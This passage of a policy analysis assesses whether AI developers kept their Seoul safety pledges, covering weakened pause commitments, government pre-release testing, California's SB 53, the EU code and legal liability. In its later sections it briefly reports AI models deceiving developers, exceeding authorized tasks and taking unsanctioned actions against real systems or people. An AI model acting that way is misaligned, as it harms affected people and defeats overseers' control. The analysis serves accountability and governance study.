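The seven signatories score about 1.4 on average, and the two non-signatories about 0.7. But the two signatories that never published a framework, Z.ai and Mistral, average only 0.6. The fairest comparison is between Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, because both are Chinese and work under the same regulations. Their scores are almost identical, and the institute attributes both largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices.

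The three leaders also did nearly everything else on the list, and all three had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Most of their lead therefore probably comes from the kind of companies they already were when they signed.

Nine companies are too few for firm conclusions, and the scores are also flawed. Signing at Seoul and publishing a framework both count towards the grade, so some of the signatories' advantage is automatic. Companies also earn marks for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, so they can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The experts chose their own weights within each area. Four companies didn't return the survey, and the institute couldn't verify the others' answers.

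### Promises revised in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause if the company could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, it replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions since then. The Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that some companies had made their restraint depend on what competitors do.

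Whether this breaks the Seoul pledge is debatable. The pledge allows a company to change its approach if it explains why, and Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's change as one that came with an explanation. But companies also pledged not to develop a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds, and the pledge makes no exception for cases where a competitor goes ahead. A framework that includes such an exception is hard to reconcile with that commitment, even if the company never uses the exception.

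If each company may relax its safeguards once a rival has done so, they can all end up with safeguards as weak as the least careful developer's without anyone breaking a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to recognize this problem. In 2026 they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. This would require a kind of agreement that their governments have not tried to negotiate.

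Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military use of their models between 2024 and 2026. In this case governments, as customers, wanted the bans lifted.

### Restraint that cost something

Some companies have limited how their products are used even when it lost them business, which is better evidence of commitment than any published document. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have found wording that let it keep the contract.

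Even so, Anthropic could not check how its military customers used the model. The Future of Life Institute describes an interview about an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children. In it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The private contract had the same weakness as the "human involvement" promises between governments, because Anthropic could state a clear limit but could not see whether anyone was observing it in substance.

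In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

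This is the clearest known case of a developer's own standard stopping a model, but the Seoul pledge probably wasn't the cause. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR analysed tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It doesn't list deceiving users or exceeding instructions, so OpenAI may have gone further than its framework required. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few customers want an agent that ignores its limits. The delay was short, as a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders haven't seen the full tests and don't know what results would have led OpenAI to release the model.

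Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos shows an even wider gap between promises and conduct. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, which a tracker of promises would have recorded as a retreat. In April it withheld the model from the public, a decision about as cautious as any developer had made. A company can just as easily act less cautiously than it promised, and its competitors cannot rely much on a promise it can drop quickly.

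### Letting governments test models first

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers also agreed to give Britain's AI institute access to new models for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to provide this access by late April 2024.

The United States did little better at first. Wang and colleagues found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that shared non-public safety information with the government. Both had signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. That institute has since become CAISI, and five companies now let it evaluate their models.

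Trump's executive order of June 2026 made such testing more formal but not compulsory. The government can easily check the promise of up to 30 days' access, because it knows whether and when a model arrived. Outsiders can't check that promise, count how many models companies submitted, or find out whether a bad result ever delayed one.

Calling the scheme "voluntary" is also slightly misleading. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models came within days of Fable 5's release, and similar ones later applied to an OpenAI model. A developer that refused the tests would have reason to worry that officials might restrict its next model too. If most companies take part, it will be hard to tell whether they are keeping a promise or avoiding a penalty, as it was with China's 2015 pledge on commercial hacking.

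Access can still reveal what no published framework would. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that in July 2026 the British institute reported 19 events, in ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people.

### How a voluntary text becomes enforceable

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, lets the state enforce a company's safety framework. A large developer of frontier models must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The fine is small for the largest developers, though a public finding that a company had ignored its safety rules might hurt it more. Stelling and colleagues add that what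 would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

The law does not tell a company how ambitious its framework has to be, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Before 2026, a bold promise was free publicity. Now breaking one can also lead to a fine, so a cautious lawyer would remove it or add "where appropriate". Downs and his colleagues would predict this, since weak enforcement tends to make promises shallower. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and two months later it weakened its older, voluntary policy. The order of events fits the theory, but competition explains the change equally well, and Anthropic could have kept the voluntary promise outside the legal document.

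SB 53 also defines an incident, which the United States and China have yet to do. It lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

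A developer has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories but allows only 72 hours for an ordinary report. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about its own policy, the company had no written requirement to notify any outside body, so the law adds a reporting duty that voluntary practice had left out.

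The definition is narrow, though, and excludes near misses. Most of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 would probably fall outside it because nobody was hurt. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that built an equally capable model with less computing power could avoid it.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and a voluntary code of practice describes one accepted way to meet them. Meta declined to sign the code and still has to comply with the Act by some other means. The code is also more exact than the Seoul text. It requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

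Mistral promised at Seoul to publish its framework but has not done so. It also signed the code, under which companies supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so European regulators may have a document that the public has never seen. If so, Mistral took the code, which has legal consequences, more seriously than its Seoul promise, which has none.

Few other governments have gone so far. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the 20 except the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The European code might also affect models offered outside the EU, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a separate model for each market would be expensive. But much of what the EU asks for is documentation, and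 a company can easily write a thorough report for EU regulators and a thin one for everyone else.

Courts offer a third route, which needs no new law. American courts generally allow a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, although breaking them doesn't by itself prove negligence. Industry practice is also evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though most of the industry didn't provide radios.

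A plaintiff could point to the testing that a dozen developers have promised and argue that the defendant should have done as much, even if the defendant never signed a commitment. A developer that followed its own framework could cite it in its defence, so the frameworks may protect companies as often as they expose them to liability.

No court appears to have decided a case about a developer's safety framework yet. Plaintiffs in the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, Google and other companies mostly claim that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves, while the frameworks mainly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The first ruling on a framework will probably come only after an accident of the kind the frameworks describe.
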